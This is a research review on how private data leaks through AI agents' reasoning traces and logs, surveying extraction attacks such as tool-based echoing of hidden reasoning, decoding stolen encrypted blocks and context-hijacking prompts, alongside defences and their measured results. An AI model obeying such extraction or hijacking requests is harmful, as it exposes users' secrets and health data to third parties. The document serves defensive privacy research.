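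On 29 October 2026 the attackers placed a malicious copy of the Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours. It could have given them remote access to the computers of up to 5,000 developers, according to Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*. Cursor said that under 0.05% of users had their logs exposed, so very few leaked credentials were enough for a serious attack. These accounts don't establish whether the credentials were in the models' reasoning or elsewhere in the logs, such as a command or a tool result.

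TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) describes a smaller leak, researched by the security company Lakera. When a developer permanently approves a command, Claude Code saves it in a hidden settings file, including any key it contains. Developers sometimes publish this file with their project by accident.

Thieves also have easier sources of secrets than encrypted reasoning. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* counted 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, far more than the 62 API keys. This may be one reason why no theft from reasoning has come to light. The comparison is less reassuring for personal data, such as a medical diagnosis, because ordinary code repositories rarely contain it.

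### Advice for people who publish logs

Panfilov and colleagues advise anyone releasing agent logs to delete every reasoning block if the agent had access to anything secret or private. They also warn against keeping raw transcripts in shared workspaces, even after cleaning the readable text.

Publishers need to remove secrets from the visible text as well as delete the reasoning, because deleting the reasoning alone would have left 640 of the 704 items in the visible text. Deletion has a drawback for people who share long runs, because anyone who continues the session won't have the model's earlier reasoning.

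Logs are best cleaned before they leave the user's computer. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which used recorded sessions to simulate how particular developers direct their agents, replaced credentials and identifying details on the participants' own machines, then uploaded only the parts of each session it needed. It warns that simulations built from recorded sessions can expose private information again. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026), a study of code review, recommends scanning both the logs and anything made from them, before analysis as well as before release.

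For logs that are already public, Panfilov and colleagues recommend treating everything the model reasoned about as disclosed. Users can replace an exposed key or password, but not a date of birth or a diagnosis. Taking the log down doesn't remove copies other people have made.

The providers' August fixes give these old logs some protection, but new ways of extracting reasoning may appear. In October the security company Xint disclosed one that worked on OpenAI's models (Mascellino, 2026, *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*). Panfilov and colleagues argue that the only lasting remedy is for providers to retire the old encryption keys and refuse any block that depends on them. That would stop customers from resuming their own old sessions with the reasoning intact, so the researchers suggest that verified owners first be allowed to have their archives re-encrypted.

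## Tests of hiding and summarising as protection

Few users will delete their agent's reasoning or ask a provider to re-encrypt it, so most depend on what the provider does by default. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hide the full trace and offer a summary instead, partly to stop competitors from copying their models. Most tests measure how well this prevents copying, so a method's result is not a reliable guide to whether it protects private information such as a user's diagnosis.

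### What hiding the trace stops

Hiding a trace keeps people from reading secrets that appear only there, but it has no effect on secrets in the answer, so its value varies a great deal between models. In Otroshi Shahreza's tests with third-party records, hiding the trace would have removed nearly all the exposure from Olmo 3.1 32B Think, which leaked almost only in its reasoning, but would have made little difference to Apertus 8B, which leaked mostly in its answers.

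Hiding the reasoning protects a secret only if nobody can extract the hidden text, which is a fair assumption for a casual reader. If the booking agent's developer stops displaying the reasoning in the chat window, the restaurant no longer sees the line about epilepsy. But the line is still in the model's context, so someone can still extract it by asking the model for it. Hiding the reasoning also doesn't prevent the accidental leaks into answers that Green and colleagues observed.

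### Extraction with fewer clues

Qu and colleagues tested several defences against EchoCoT, their tool-based extraction attack. EchoCoT relies on the number of reasoning tokens that providers report for each response. Each test used 100 public reasoning questions and the same near-verbatim standard as before. "Retuned" means that the attacker adapted the wording to the defence.

| Defence | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.5-Plus | GLM-5.2 | Mean |
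|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 24% | 48% | 46.0% |
| Remove the trace after the first tool call | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Protective system prompt | 15% | 0% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Protective system prompt, attack retuned | 29% | 0% | 0% | 9.7% |
| Hide the reasoning count | 25% | 2% | 17% | 14.7% |
| Hide the reasoning count, attack retuned | 49% | 5% | 37% | 30.3% |
| Hide all counts, attacker takes the last copy | 29% | 0% | 16% | 15.0% |
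| Hide all counts, attacker takes the longest copy | 23% | 0% | 13% | 12.0% |
| Hide all counts, attacker takes the copy closest to the summary | 27% | 1% | 13% | 13.7% |
| Misreport the count by up to 10% | 31% | 1% | 19% | 17.0% |
| Misreport the count by 20% to 30% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 13.0% |

Qu and colleagues treat removing the trace as an upper limit on what a defence could achieve, because agents need their reasoning between tool calls.

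Hiding only the reasoning count gave much less protection. Providers still report total usage for billing, so an attacker can estimate the reasoning count by subtracting the visible text from the total. If a request used 3,000 tokens, of which 800 were input and 200 were visible output, about 2,000 were reasoning. An attacker who used this estimate to retune the wording succeeded about two-thirds as often as without the defence.

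With every usage figure hidden, the attacker could not tell which copy was the right length. But extraction still sometimes worked without token counts or a summary. Taking the last copy succeeded in 15% of cases, and taking the longest succeeded in 12%.

Even these rates probably overstate how well the defence works. Without counts, the researchers had no feedback for tuning the tool's replies, so they used their hand-written version. That version had succeeded in only about 20% of cases on the full set of 360 test questions, even with the counts available. Most of the fall from 46% therefore seems to come from weaker wording. An attacker who had tuned the wording before the provider hid the counts could keep using it. Hiding all usage would also prevent customers who pay by the token from checking their bills.

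The best practical result came from a system prompt that told the model to treat tool results as untrusted and not to reveal, reproduce or archive its reasoning. An agent's developer can add such a prompt without the provider's help. Qwen and GLM produced no near-verbatim copies even after the attacker retuned the wording, though with zero successes in 100 attempts the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. DeepSeek's rate was 29%, so a prompt that protects one model can fail on another.

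This is a better result than Otroshi Shahreza got by telling models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning, probably because Qu and colleagues' prompt applies to what the model writes in a tool call. Models seem to follow instructions much better in their output than in their reasoning traces.

The tests used no personal data, and they are a poor guide to whether a single secret is safe. They count an incomplete copy as a failed extraction, even if it includes the one line that mentions epilepsy. An attacker who wants only that line doesn't need the most complete copy, so a token count is less useful to them. Misreporting the count would also do little against the side channel in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, because an error of 30% is unlikely to hide the difference between Matthew Green's very long calculation and his simple one.

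### How a summary can leak or mislead

A second model writes the summary, and it is typically cheaper and less capable than the one that did the reasoning. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) found that the summaries for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini had a median length of 592 tokens, roughly a quarter of the hidden trace, and that nearly all were first-person prose under bold headings. Much of what the summary leaves out is detail. In one of Qu and colleagues' examples, the summary for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reports only that the model is ready to implement its solution, while the reasoning they extracted contains the code.

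A summary can fail by repeating a secret from the trace or by misreporting the reasoning. Suppose the booking agent has reasoned that its user is 41 and has epilepsy, and that the restaurant needs neither fact. A safe summary would be "I filled in the required fields and left the optional ones empty." The summary "The user is 41 and has epilepsy, but a reservation needs neither, so I left both boxes empty" would leak both facts. "I decided not to mention the user's medical condition" falls in between, because it omits the diagnosis but reveals that the user has a condition.

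The leaking version describes what the agent did more informatively, so a summariser designed only for accuracy may well produce it. That version is harmless if only the user reads it, but harmful if the restaurant shares the chat window or a stranger obtains the log. To choose correctly, the summariser would need information about who will read the summary and what that reader is allowed to know.

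Shortening a reasoning trace is not enough to protect the secrets in it. If a summariser kept one sentence in five at random, a diagnosis mentioned in one sentence would have a 20% chance of appearing in the summary, but one mentioned in five sentences would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵). Real summarisers keep what seems important, which often includes facts that explain the agent's decision.

A search found no study that measures how many of a trace's secrets survive in its summary. Ahrend and colleagues, for example, looked for personal data in visible steps and answers. The nearest evidence is a by-product of Qiao and colleagues' test of agents that draw sensitive conclusions about a user. The 68% "trace leakage" they reported for Gemini 3.5 Flash was measured in summaries.

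That is good evidence that summaries can pass on secrets, and often do in some tasks. It doesn't show what share of secrets the summariser removed, because the researchers couldn't see the full traces. The conclusions also usually ended up in the agent's own report, so the summariser was probably more likely to keep them than a stray card number.

### Summaries compared with decoded traces

Panfilov and colleagues used their decoding attack to compare summaries with the reasoning behind them, a comparison that is rarely possible. On programming problems, the Claude models' hidden traces were about five times as long as the summaries.

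To find out what the summaries changed, the researchers decoded traces for problems from AIME 2025, an American school mathematics competition. They kept only traces whose length was within 5% of the provider's reported token count. This left 18 from Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol, with at most one per problem for each model. They used AI models to suggest possible discrepancies, then checked every summary against its trace by hand.

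In 9 of the 18 Opus traces, the model gave the answer before deriving it. In 8 of those 9 cases the summary also gave the answer first, so the count is mainly evidence about how Opus worked rather than about what summaries hide. Opus seems to have recalled answers to published problems and then checked them. The researchers class the ninth case as different because of one phrase. After giving the answer, the trace continues "Let me verify by computing", where the summary has "Let me set up coordinates". Someone who read only the summary could think the answer came from the calculation.

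Other examples show clearer distortions. In one, Opus recalled a value for an area, marked it with a question mark and abandoned it. The summary states that value as fact, two sentences before the different value that Opus calculated. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol worked through a counting problem and ended with a few remarks about how to present its answer. The summary covers only those remarks and omits the mathematics.

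Similar errors could matter for privacy. An agent might wonder whether a request for a table away from flashing lights means that the user has epilepsy, then drop the idea. A summary that stated this guess as fact would record a diagnosis that nobody had made. A summary that covered only the end of the reasoning could instead hide from the user that the agent had considered their health. The absence of private information from a summary is therefore weak evidence that the full trace, or the encrypted block in the log, contains none.

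The comparison can't show how common such errors are. It covers only 33 mathematics traces from two models, and of the distortions, the researchers give a total only for early answers. The length filter may also have skewed the sample. The competition has 30 problems, so if the researchers tried them all, the filter removed 12 Opus traces and 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Traces that are hard to decode may also be hard to summarise, in which case the sample would understate the problem. But some differences in wording could be the decoder's mistakes, since a weaker model copying thousands of words might change "verify" or drop a question mark.

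### Rebuilding a trace from the answer

An attacker who cannot extract a proprietary model's hidden trace can try to write a substitute for it. Zhang and colleagues do this with a method they call trace inversion. They first collect questions, answers and readable traces from an open-weight model, and have another model summarise the traces in the proprietary model's style. They then train an inversion model to predict each trace t from its question x, answer y and summary b, by minimising −log p(t | x, y, b). Finally, they give the inversion model the proprietary model's answers and summaries, and it writes a long trace for each pair.

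The reconstructions partly resemble real traces. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on DeepSeek-R1, whose traces are public, after training the inversion model on the output of a much weaker model. The reconstructed traces averaged 4,972 tokens, compared with 6,131 for the real ones, and scored 52.8 out of 100 for shared words. A model given the same material and asked to write a trace scored 35.4, so a large part of the overlap comes from discussing the same problem.

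The reconstructed traces are useful as training data. Zhang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on traces reconstructed from GPT-5.4 mini, and it solved 76.0% of a standard set of mathematics problems, compared with 68.4% after training on answers alone and 71.2% with no extra training. Traces reconstructed without the summaries gave 71.8%. Collecting 10,000 answers and summaries cost about $173. An attacker's realistic alternative was to train on DeepSeek-R1's freely available traces, which gave 72.2%. Inversion helped more when the attacker had only a weak model, raising the score from 63.2% to 73.2%.

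Lu and colleagues, who used Qwen3 models as the targets, found a smaller benefit. Their figures imply that training on inverted traces was only about 2% better than training on summaries. In Zhang and colleagues' test, training on GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers gave a very poor score of 19.8%. The protection a provider gains by offering only summaries therefore seems to depend on the models and on how the summaries are written.

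None of this shows that inversion can recover a particular secret. The inversion model works only from x, y and b. If the user's diagnosis neither appears in them nor affects them, the reconstructed trace can contain it only by a lucky guess. Given the booking agent's completed form, an inversion model might write that the user is 35 and vegetarian, but these plausible details would be guesses. If the answer depends on the secret, such as when the agent asks for a table away from flashing lights, the model might infer epilepsy, but the restaurant's staff might infer it too. The restaurant also doesn't have the user's original request, whereas Zhang and colleagues' attacker had written the request.

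They accept this limit, arguing that someone who only wants to train a model doesn't need an accurate reconstruction. Qu and colleagues tested a reconstruction method based on this work, using 360 questions for each of three models. It never produced a near-verbatim copy of a real trace, and only 9% to 16% of the real traces' tokens appeared in matching passages. Inversion gives providers reason to doubt that hiding reasoning protects their models, but it gives users little reason to worry.

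### Changing how providers store and return reasoning

Other defences change what the provider stores, what it sends to the customer and which requests it accepts. Panfilov and colleagues propose or discuss all the defences below, and providers already use several. The drawbacks are inferred from how the services work, because nobody has published measurements of them.

| Change | Attack it stops | Attack it leaves | Main cost |
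|---|---|---|---|
| Keep traces on the provider's server | Decoding blocks from a log | Requests to the live agent | Storage and a more complex service |
| Bind blocks to a user | Replay from a stranger's account | Replay from the same account | Other people cannot resume a shared session with its reasoning |
| Bind blocks to a conversation | Replay of a single block elsewhere | Replay of a complete log | Harder to shorten or branch a conversation |
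| Refuse blocks from other models | Decoding by a weaker model | Extraction through the original model | Reasoning lost when switching models |
| Revoke blocks or keys | Decoding after the revocation | Use of text already decoded | Old sessions lose their reasoning |
| Delete reasoning after each turn | Requests in later turns | Requests within the turn | Less continuity on long tasks |
| Train models to refuse | Recognisable requests for the trace | Disguised requests and side channels | Possible refusal of innocent requests |

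With server storage, the customer's software receives a random identifier instead of an encrypted block, so a stolen log contains nothing to decode. The provider must still check that whoever presents the identifier owns the session, and the model still reads the reasoning during a live conversation, so Panfilov and colleagues go too far when they argue that server storage rules out replay and extraction completely. Server storage also conflicts with the requests of customers who have asked a provider to retain none of their data.

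Binding a block to a user is cheaper, because the provider can put an account number in the block's associated data and store nothing. Binding a block to its conversation is harder, because customers have good reasons to edit conversations. Panfilov and colleagues suggest linking each block to the one before it:

hₙ₊₁ = H(user ‖ session ‖ H(Rₙ ‖ s₂) ‖ s₁)

Here H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint; ‖ joins pieces of text; Rₙ is the reasoning in block n; and s₁ and s₂ are random values. The provider puts the fingerprint hₙ₊₁ in the associated data of block n + 1. This links the block to its predecessor, its session and its user.

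Under a strict version of this rule, a customer who shortened a ten-block conversation by deleting blocks 3 to 6 would break the chain, and the server would reject blocks 7 to 10. The researchers therefore propose a weaker guarantee, that the remaining blocks are in their original order. The provider would keep a few combined fingerprints for each conversation and check the remaining blocks against them.

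They also list a stronger property, that a provider should never accept the same block twice. Taken literally, this would break ordinary use, because the customer's software sends earlier blocks back with each new request. The provider would also have to keep a record of every block it had seen, which would bring back some of the storage that encrypted blocks avoid.

Refusing blocks from other models prevents attackers from using a weaker model as the decoder, but customers lose the earlier reasoning whenever they switch models. Anthropic's compromise for its newer models is to let only stronger models read a weaker one's blocks. This does not stop planted blocks, which passed from a weaker model to a stronger one in both of Panfilov and colleagues' demonstrations, so a provider that uses this compromise also needs the account or conversation check.

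After a theft, a provider could watch for the same block arriving in many different sessions, then revoke that block or the key behind it. This might catch someone decoding thousands of logs, but a thief with one stolen block may never trigger an alarm. Retiring a key protects every old log at once. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers first accept both old and new blocks for a fixed period so that customers can convert their archives, but the old blocks would remain vulnerable to any new decoding method during that time.

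None of the changes so far affects the restaurant, because its messages reach the original model in the original conversation. Deleting the reasoning after each turn helps only if the restaurant's request arrives in a later turn, and an agent can complete the whole booking in one turn. Some providers offer deletion as an option, and recent Qwen models have a setting for it. If the provider also never returns the reasoning, the log contains no block to steal. However, the agent may have to work things out again in the next turn, and could write the diagnosis down again. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved towards keeping the reasoning between turns in their newer models.

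Refusal training is the only change in the table that applies to requests within a turn. It has to cover disguised requests and every model that can read a block, including the cheapest. The lack of outright refusals among EchoCoT's short copies suggests that the three open-weight models had little such training or didn't recognise the attack. Qu and colleagues leave safety training against the attack to future work, as do Panfilov and colleagues.

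An innocent question can look very similar to an attack. A diner and a restaurant might both ask the agent to explain why it left a box empty. A model that refuses both is safer but less helpful, and to answer only the diner it has to identify who is asking.

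## Trials of redaction, steering and training

A model doesn't need to refuse to repeat a secret that its reasoning trace never contained. Researchers have tried to keep private data out of the trace by withholding it before the model reasons, changing how the model reasons, or editing the text afterwards.

### Withholding data before the model reasons

An agent cannot copy private data, such as a diagnosis, that it has never read. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) applies this principle by splitting a personal agent into two language models. The first, the minimiser, reads the user's task and whole profile and selects the data that the task needs. The second receives only that selection and talks to the outside party, such as a restaurant. The minimiser never receives the outside party's messages, so they cannot make it release more data. If the restaurant has a good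 reason to ask for something else, the agent can pass the request to the user.

The researchers tested this design against what they call context hijacking, in which the outsider invents a situation that would justify sharing the data. In one example, the outsider tells an agent booking a restaurant that aliens have invaded and that it must reveal the user's age to protect the Earth. The researchers measured privacy as the share of inappropriate requests that fail to obtain the data, and utility as the share of appropriate requests that the agent answers correctly.

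| Model | Privacy under attack, no minimiser | Privacy under attack, with minimiser | Utility on ordinary questions, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 45% | 97% | 99%, 89% |
| Gemini Pro | 38% | 92% | 74%, 66% |
| GPT-4 | 31% | 87% | 80%, 79% |
| Mistral Large | 35% | 91% | 87%, 83% |

Today's models would probably see through the alien story, but the design doesn't depend on whether they do. Its weak point is the minimiser's judgement. On a harder version of the test, Gemini Ultra's minimiser withheld 90% of the fields that the task did not call for. It withheld physical health conditions only 82% of the time when the task did not call for them, and age only 50% of the time, so it would often have let the diner's age through.

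The minimiser also needs a clear description of the task. When the researchers gave it only the general area, such as scheduling or recommendations, the share of unneeded fields it withheld fell from 90% to 57%. The share fell from 91% to 82% for booking a table, and from 89% to 37% for suggesting a restaurant. A user who gives short, vague instructions would get much less protection.

Bagdasarian and colleagues did not examine reasoning traces, but it follows from the design that the second model can't restate a field it has not received. It can sometimes guess one, such as a name from an email address. The minimiser has to read the whole profile, so if it is a reasoning model, its own trace may contain all of it. The restaurant can't reach that trace, but somebody who steals the logs might, so the minimiser is safest on the user's own device.

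*MINIM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a minimiser that filters the structured text version of a screen, which many agents read, before anything goes to the remote model. A small local model scores each element of the screen from 0 to 10 for sensitivity and for necessity to the current task. The minimiser removes elements with low necessity and keeps the rest, replacing any sensitive values with placeholders. If the task is to answer an email, for example, the remote model should receive the email but not the login code in a notification beside it.

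In training, each error in the necessity score counts in proportion to

1 + λ · (s/10) · (1 − n/10)

where λ sets how much extra weight goes to sensitive, unneeded data. An error about the login code (s = 10, n = 0) has a weight of 1 + λ, while an error about a fully necessary element has a weight of 1.

Yu and colleagues built 5,403 combinations of screens and tasks from simulated shopping, Reddit and Gmail pages, with invented secrets added. They report that the program substantially reduced the leakage of irrelevant sensitive data while keeping what the tasks needed. However, they assumed an inquisitive server and no prompt injection. The program has to read the screen to filter it, and an attacker may have written some of the text there, whereas an attacker cannot reach the minimiser in AirGapAgent.

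How much private data a developer can withhold from a prompt also depends on the remote model. According to *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025), more capable models need less of this data, but the leading models of the time were poor at predicting the minimum a request required.

Minimisation cannot remove data that the task requires. The booking agent needs the card number, unless the model can enter a placeholder in the form and software on the user's device can then replace it with the number. Minimisation also does little to stop an agent from drawing conclusions from harmless-looking facts, as when the agent preparing an expense report inferred that its user was looking for a new job.

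### Prompting and fine-tuning for private reasoning

The easiest way to protect the remaining data is to ask the model not to write it down. In Otroshi Shahreza's tests, adding a single sentence with this request made no significant difference. Das, Chintha and colleagues (2026) used a much longer prompt in *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts*, with a list of many kinds of personal data and an instruction to replace each item with a placeholder and reason only with the placeholders.

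They compared this with fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on examples. They created 350 medical and financial questions with sample answers whose reasoning avoids personal data. The test questions covered six situations, including personal data that was not needed to answer the question, data that was needed, and manipulative requests based on claims of authority or urgency.

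Das and colleagues measured leakage in two ways. They had GPT-4o mini give each reply a privacy score out of 100, and they calculated the share of the trace's tokens that contained personal data from the prompt. The table gives both results, calculated from the averages and changes they report.

| Model | Privacy score: untreated, prompted, fine-tuned | Private share of trace: untreated, prompted, fine-tuned |
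|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93, 99, 97 | 5.0%, 5.8%, 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 60, 80, 83 | 6.8%, 7.6%, 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67, 80, 92 | 3.0%, 1.3%, 0.8% |
| Phi-4 | 85, 99, 90 | 12.1%, 2.5%, 1.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 78, 97, 82 | 8.2%, 4.1%, below zero |

The researchers conclude that prompting works better for strong models and fine-tuning for weaker ones, and the abstract of a later version repeats this. The privacy scores fit that pattern, but when leakage is measured by token counts, fine-tuning did better for all five models and the prompt slightly increased leakage in two. One of the figures must be wrong, because the change reported for QwQ-32B after fine-tuning would make its leakage negative. Both methods probably reduce leakage, but this evidence doesn't show which is better for a given model.

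GPT-4o mini also scored utility, which fell by at most 3.3 points. The untreated models scored between 97 and 99, so the questions were easy, and harder tasks might reveal a loss that these missed. The prompt also allows the model to refuse politely if a task requires it to use or reveal personal data. One training example similarly teaches it to refuse a request for a patient's address and insurance number, without considering who is asking. A booking agent trained this way might refuse to give the restaurant the card number, even though contextual privacy permits sharing it.

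All versions of the models leaked most on the manipulative questions. Fine-tuned models leaked less than prompted ones on these questions, as one might expect, since an attacker's instructions can compete more directly with a prompt than with training.

### Steering the model's internal activity

Batra, Tillman and colleagues (2025), in *SALT*, tried to change the reasoning without a new prompt or any training. As a model reads text, each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers. The researchers ran models on Green and colleagues' profile test and sorted the results by whether the trace leaked. They then averaged the numbers at the last token of the prompt for each group, giving μ_leak and μ_non, and calculated the direction from one to the other:

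Ŝ = (μ_leak − μ_non) / ‖μ_leak − μ_non‖

When the model receives a new prompt, the software changes the numbers H at the same place, in the final layer, to

H′ = H + λŜ

Here λ sets the strength of the change. Ŝ points towards leaking, so λ must be negative to push the model away from it. Batra and colleagues used 15% of the prompts to find the direction, 15% to choose λ and the other 2,912 for the test.

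| Model | Traces that leaked, before and after | Utility, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 72.7%, 59.5% | 81.2%, 84.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.5%, 31.6% | 75.8%, 71.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-1.5B | 7.7%, 5.3% | 10.6%, 10.9% |

The paper describes these results as reductions of 18%, 18% and 31% relative to each model's starting rate. These equal 13, 7 and 2 percentage points. The 31% reduction is the least meaningful, because the smallest model gave a useful answer only about a tenth of the time and had little to leak. Even after steering, QwQ-32B put inappropriate data in more than half of its traces.

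There is also reason to doubt that the effect would carry over to other tasks, because the test used the same invented people and scenarios as the prompts that supplied the direction. The change is very small. If it applies to the final layer's output, it can directly affect only the first token of the trace, and any later effect must come through that token. A 13-point reduction from such a change would be surprising, so the result needs replication.

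Steering requires access to the model's internal activity. Providers and anyone running an open-weight model could use it, but a developer who rents a commercial model could not.

### Separate training for the trace and the answer

Puerto and colleagues trained models to follow instructions, without including anything about privacy. The models then followed instructions more often in their reasoning traces but less often in their answers. On the standard instruction test, the version of Qwen3 14B that did best in its traces followed 68% of instructions there, up from 38%, while its rate in answers fell from 90% to 54%.

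Their solution, Staged Decoding, uses two adapters, small sets of parameters added to a model without altering the original ones. The model writes its trace with an adapter trained for reasoning. When it writes the marker that ends the trace, software swaps in an adapter trained for answers. The swap took about 13 milliseconds in a timing test, or 0.1% of the time needed for a short reply. With both adapters, Qwen3 14B followed 68% of instructions in its trace and 87% in its answers.

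Puerto and colleagues then tested privacy in two ways. In PasswordEval, the model has a confidential fact that it may reveal only to a user who gives the right password. It must never write the password, and it must keep the fact out of its trace. This resembles guarding somebody else's records, whereas PEEP concerns data that users supplied themselves. PEEP contains 2,062 prompts from people's conversations with chatbots, in which private details such as names are marked. The model has to respond without repeating those details in its trace or answer.

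Each pair of figures in the table gives the result for the original model and then for Staged Decoding.

| Model | PasswordEval privacy | PEEP privacy | PEEP privacy, answers only | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 42%, 23% | 35%, 43% | 51%, 44% | 28%, 15% |
| Qwen3 4B | 41%, 54% | 46%, 67% | 78%, 74% | 41%, 22% |
| Qwen3 8B | 41%, 85% | 52%, 66% | 85%, 77% | 41%, 23% |
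| Qwen3 14B | 41%, 93% | 56%, 88% | 95%, 90% | 45%, 28% |
| Phi-4 3.8B | 27%, 52% | 40%, 74% | 64%, 75% | 35%, 20% |
| Phi-4 14B | 74%, 90% | 48%, 77% | 97%, 82% | 41%, 26% |

Overall privacy, which covers both the trace and the answer, rose by an average of 21.65 points on PasswordEval and 22.69 on PEEP, mostly because the traces became more private. On PasswordEval, the privacy of Qwen3 14B's traces rose from 12% to 90%, while its answers were almost perfectly private before and after.

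On PEEP, the answers became less private in five of the six models. With those models, a user whose provider already hides the trace gains little from a more private trace and loses privacy in the answers. Phi-4 14B, for example, would leak fewer secrets into a log but reveal more of them in its replies.

The mathematics scores fell by 14 to 19 points, or about two-fifths on average. The test problems, some of them from competitions, are harder than the school exercises in the training data. Puerto and colleagues suspect that their small training set, of 1,000 to 3,000 examples, caused some overfitting, and they cite earlier evidence of a trade-off between reasoning ability and following instructions. The shortness of the examples may also have contributed. The rewritten traces shown in the paper are only a few sentences long, and a model that learned to reason that briefly would copy fewer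 secrets but also solve fewer hard problems.

The drop in usefulness was much less consistent on the privacy tests themselves. When the user gave the right password, Qwen3 14B revealed the fact in 83% of cases, up from 73%, while Qwen3 4B fell from 78% to 62%. On PEEP, a language model rated the replies from 1 to 5, and the average rating fell for five of the six models, by between 0.1 and 0.6 points. Users might accept weaker mathematics in a booking agent but be less willing to accept it in an agent that prepares tax returns.

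Qwen3 8B produced an empty trace for more than half of the PEEP prompts, and the researchers excluded those replies from the privacy scores. They attribute most malformed replies to using compressed versions of the models to save memory.

### Whether a cleaner trace survives an extraction attack

Puerto and colleagues also used the PEEP prompts to run Green and colleagues' extraction attack, in which the attacker asks the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer.

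| Model | Private answers under attack, original | Private answers under attack, Staged Decoding | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 28.5% | 42.8% | +14.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 36.7% | 35.7% | −1.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.5% | 41.2% | +2.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 31.7% | 41.8% | +10.0 |
| Phi-4 3.8B | 49.9% | 58.4% | +8.5 |
| Phi-4 14B | 78.4% | 64.8% | −13.7 |

The average gain was only 3.5 points. Three models improved by a statistically significant amount and Phi-4 14B declined by one, while the other two changes could be due to chance. The results don't suggest that training a model to obey instructions makes it obey an attacker more readily. In five of the six cases, the attack lowered the privacy of answers by less under Staged Decoding than in the original model. Phi-4 14B was one of the five, but its answers were already less private than the original model's before the attack, so it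 had less privacy to lose.

Qwen3 14B's traces were 86% private on ordinary PEEP prompts, but under attack the model still revealed private details in 58% of its answers. This is probably because the details were also in the user's prompt.

### Redacting the trace before the answer

Instead of teaching a model to avoid private values, software can remove them once it has written them. Green and colleagues call their version RANA, for "Reason, Anonymise, Answer". It works as follows:

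1. The model reasons normally until it writes the marker that ends its trace.
2. GPT-4o mini finds the personal data in the trace, and software replaces each value with a placeholder, so that "John Doe" becomes a tag for a name.
3. The model continues from the edited trace and writes its answer.

In the diner example, the trace would contain a placeholder instead of the user's age, and a note that the restaurant does not need the age. The profile in the model's context would still list the age as 41.

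The researchers tried this on the eight reasoning models in their profile test. The privacy scores below are for the answers.

| Model | Utility, before and after | Privacy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 85%, 72% | 72%, 78% |
| R1-Llama-70B | 85%, 70% | 89%, 92% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 82%, 67% | 88%, 92% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 76%, 64% | 92%, 94% |
| QwQ-32B | 80%, 78% | 87%, 87% |
| s1-32B | 77%, 67% | 86%, 86% |
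| s1.1-32B | 86%, 83% | 68%, 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61%, 66% | 95%, 95% |

On average, privacy rose by 3.13 points and utility fell by 8.13. Green and colleagues suggest that the placeholders make a model more cautious about sharing anything. Some models may also have copied a placeholder into an answer that should have contained the real value, which would count in the scoring as sharing nothing. If so, software could recover some of the lost utility by replacing the placeholder with the real value whenever the recipient is entitled to it.

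The placeholders had little effect on QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. When the researchers changed "Female" to "Woman" in finished traces, these two models were the least affected and consistently gave the version in the user's profile. This helps explain why the placeholders had little effect, since such a model can look up the age in the profile again if a placeholder hides it in the trace. It doesn't explain the result for s1-32B, which lost 10 points of utility and gained no privacy.

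If the concern is stolen logs, the models that ignored the placeholders are the best candidates for RANA. Their answers stayed about as useful as before, and software can still store the redacted trace instead of the original. The 3-point average gain excludes this benefit because it covers only what the models revealed in their answers.

RANA protects secrets only if the detector finds all of them and nobody sees the original trace first. A service that displays reasoning as the model writes it would show the secrets before they could be redacted. Das and colleagues object that redaction moves the weak point to the redacting model and the moment of transfer. GPT-4o mini runs on OpenAI's servers, so this version also sends the trace to another company, which a local detector would avoid.

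### Detecting secrets in finished text

Ahrend and colleagues tested how well different detectors find personal data in models' written steps and answers. They compared four kinds.

The first and simplest detector used rules, such as treating an "@" as a sign of an email address. The second was a classifier trained on 2,220 examples to recognise leaks from word frequencies. The third, GLiNER2, is an entity recogniser, a small model that labels names, numbers and similar items in text. The fourth was a language model acting as a judge, and both OpenAI's o4-mini and Claude Opus were tried in this role.

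They scored each detector by F1, which combines the share of leaks it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. They also calculated a version weighted by risk:

F1_risk = Σ wₖF1ₖ / Σ wₖ

The weight wₖ is 1 for mild types of data such as names, 3 for medium types such as phone numbers, and 9 for the high-risk types, card and social security numbers. There are four mild types, five medium and two high-risk, so the high-risk types account for 18/37 of the score, or almost half.

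| Detector | Leaks caught | Plain F1 | Risk-weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 41% | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Word-frequency classifier | 32% | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| GLiNER2 | 56% | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| o4-mini as judge | 49% | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus as judge | 85% | 0.85 | 0.74 |

Opus caught the most leaks overall, but GLiNER2 scored best when leaks were weighted by risk. On that measure, Opus scored above 0.99 out of 1 on text from Llama 3.3 and Mixtral but only 0.26 on text from DeepSeek-R1, while GLiNER2 never scored below 0.62. The crude rules scored 0.64 on the DeepSeek-R1 text, narrowly beating every other detector.

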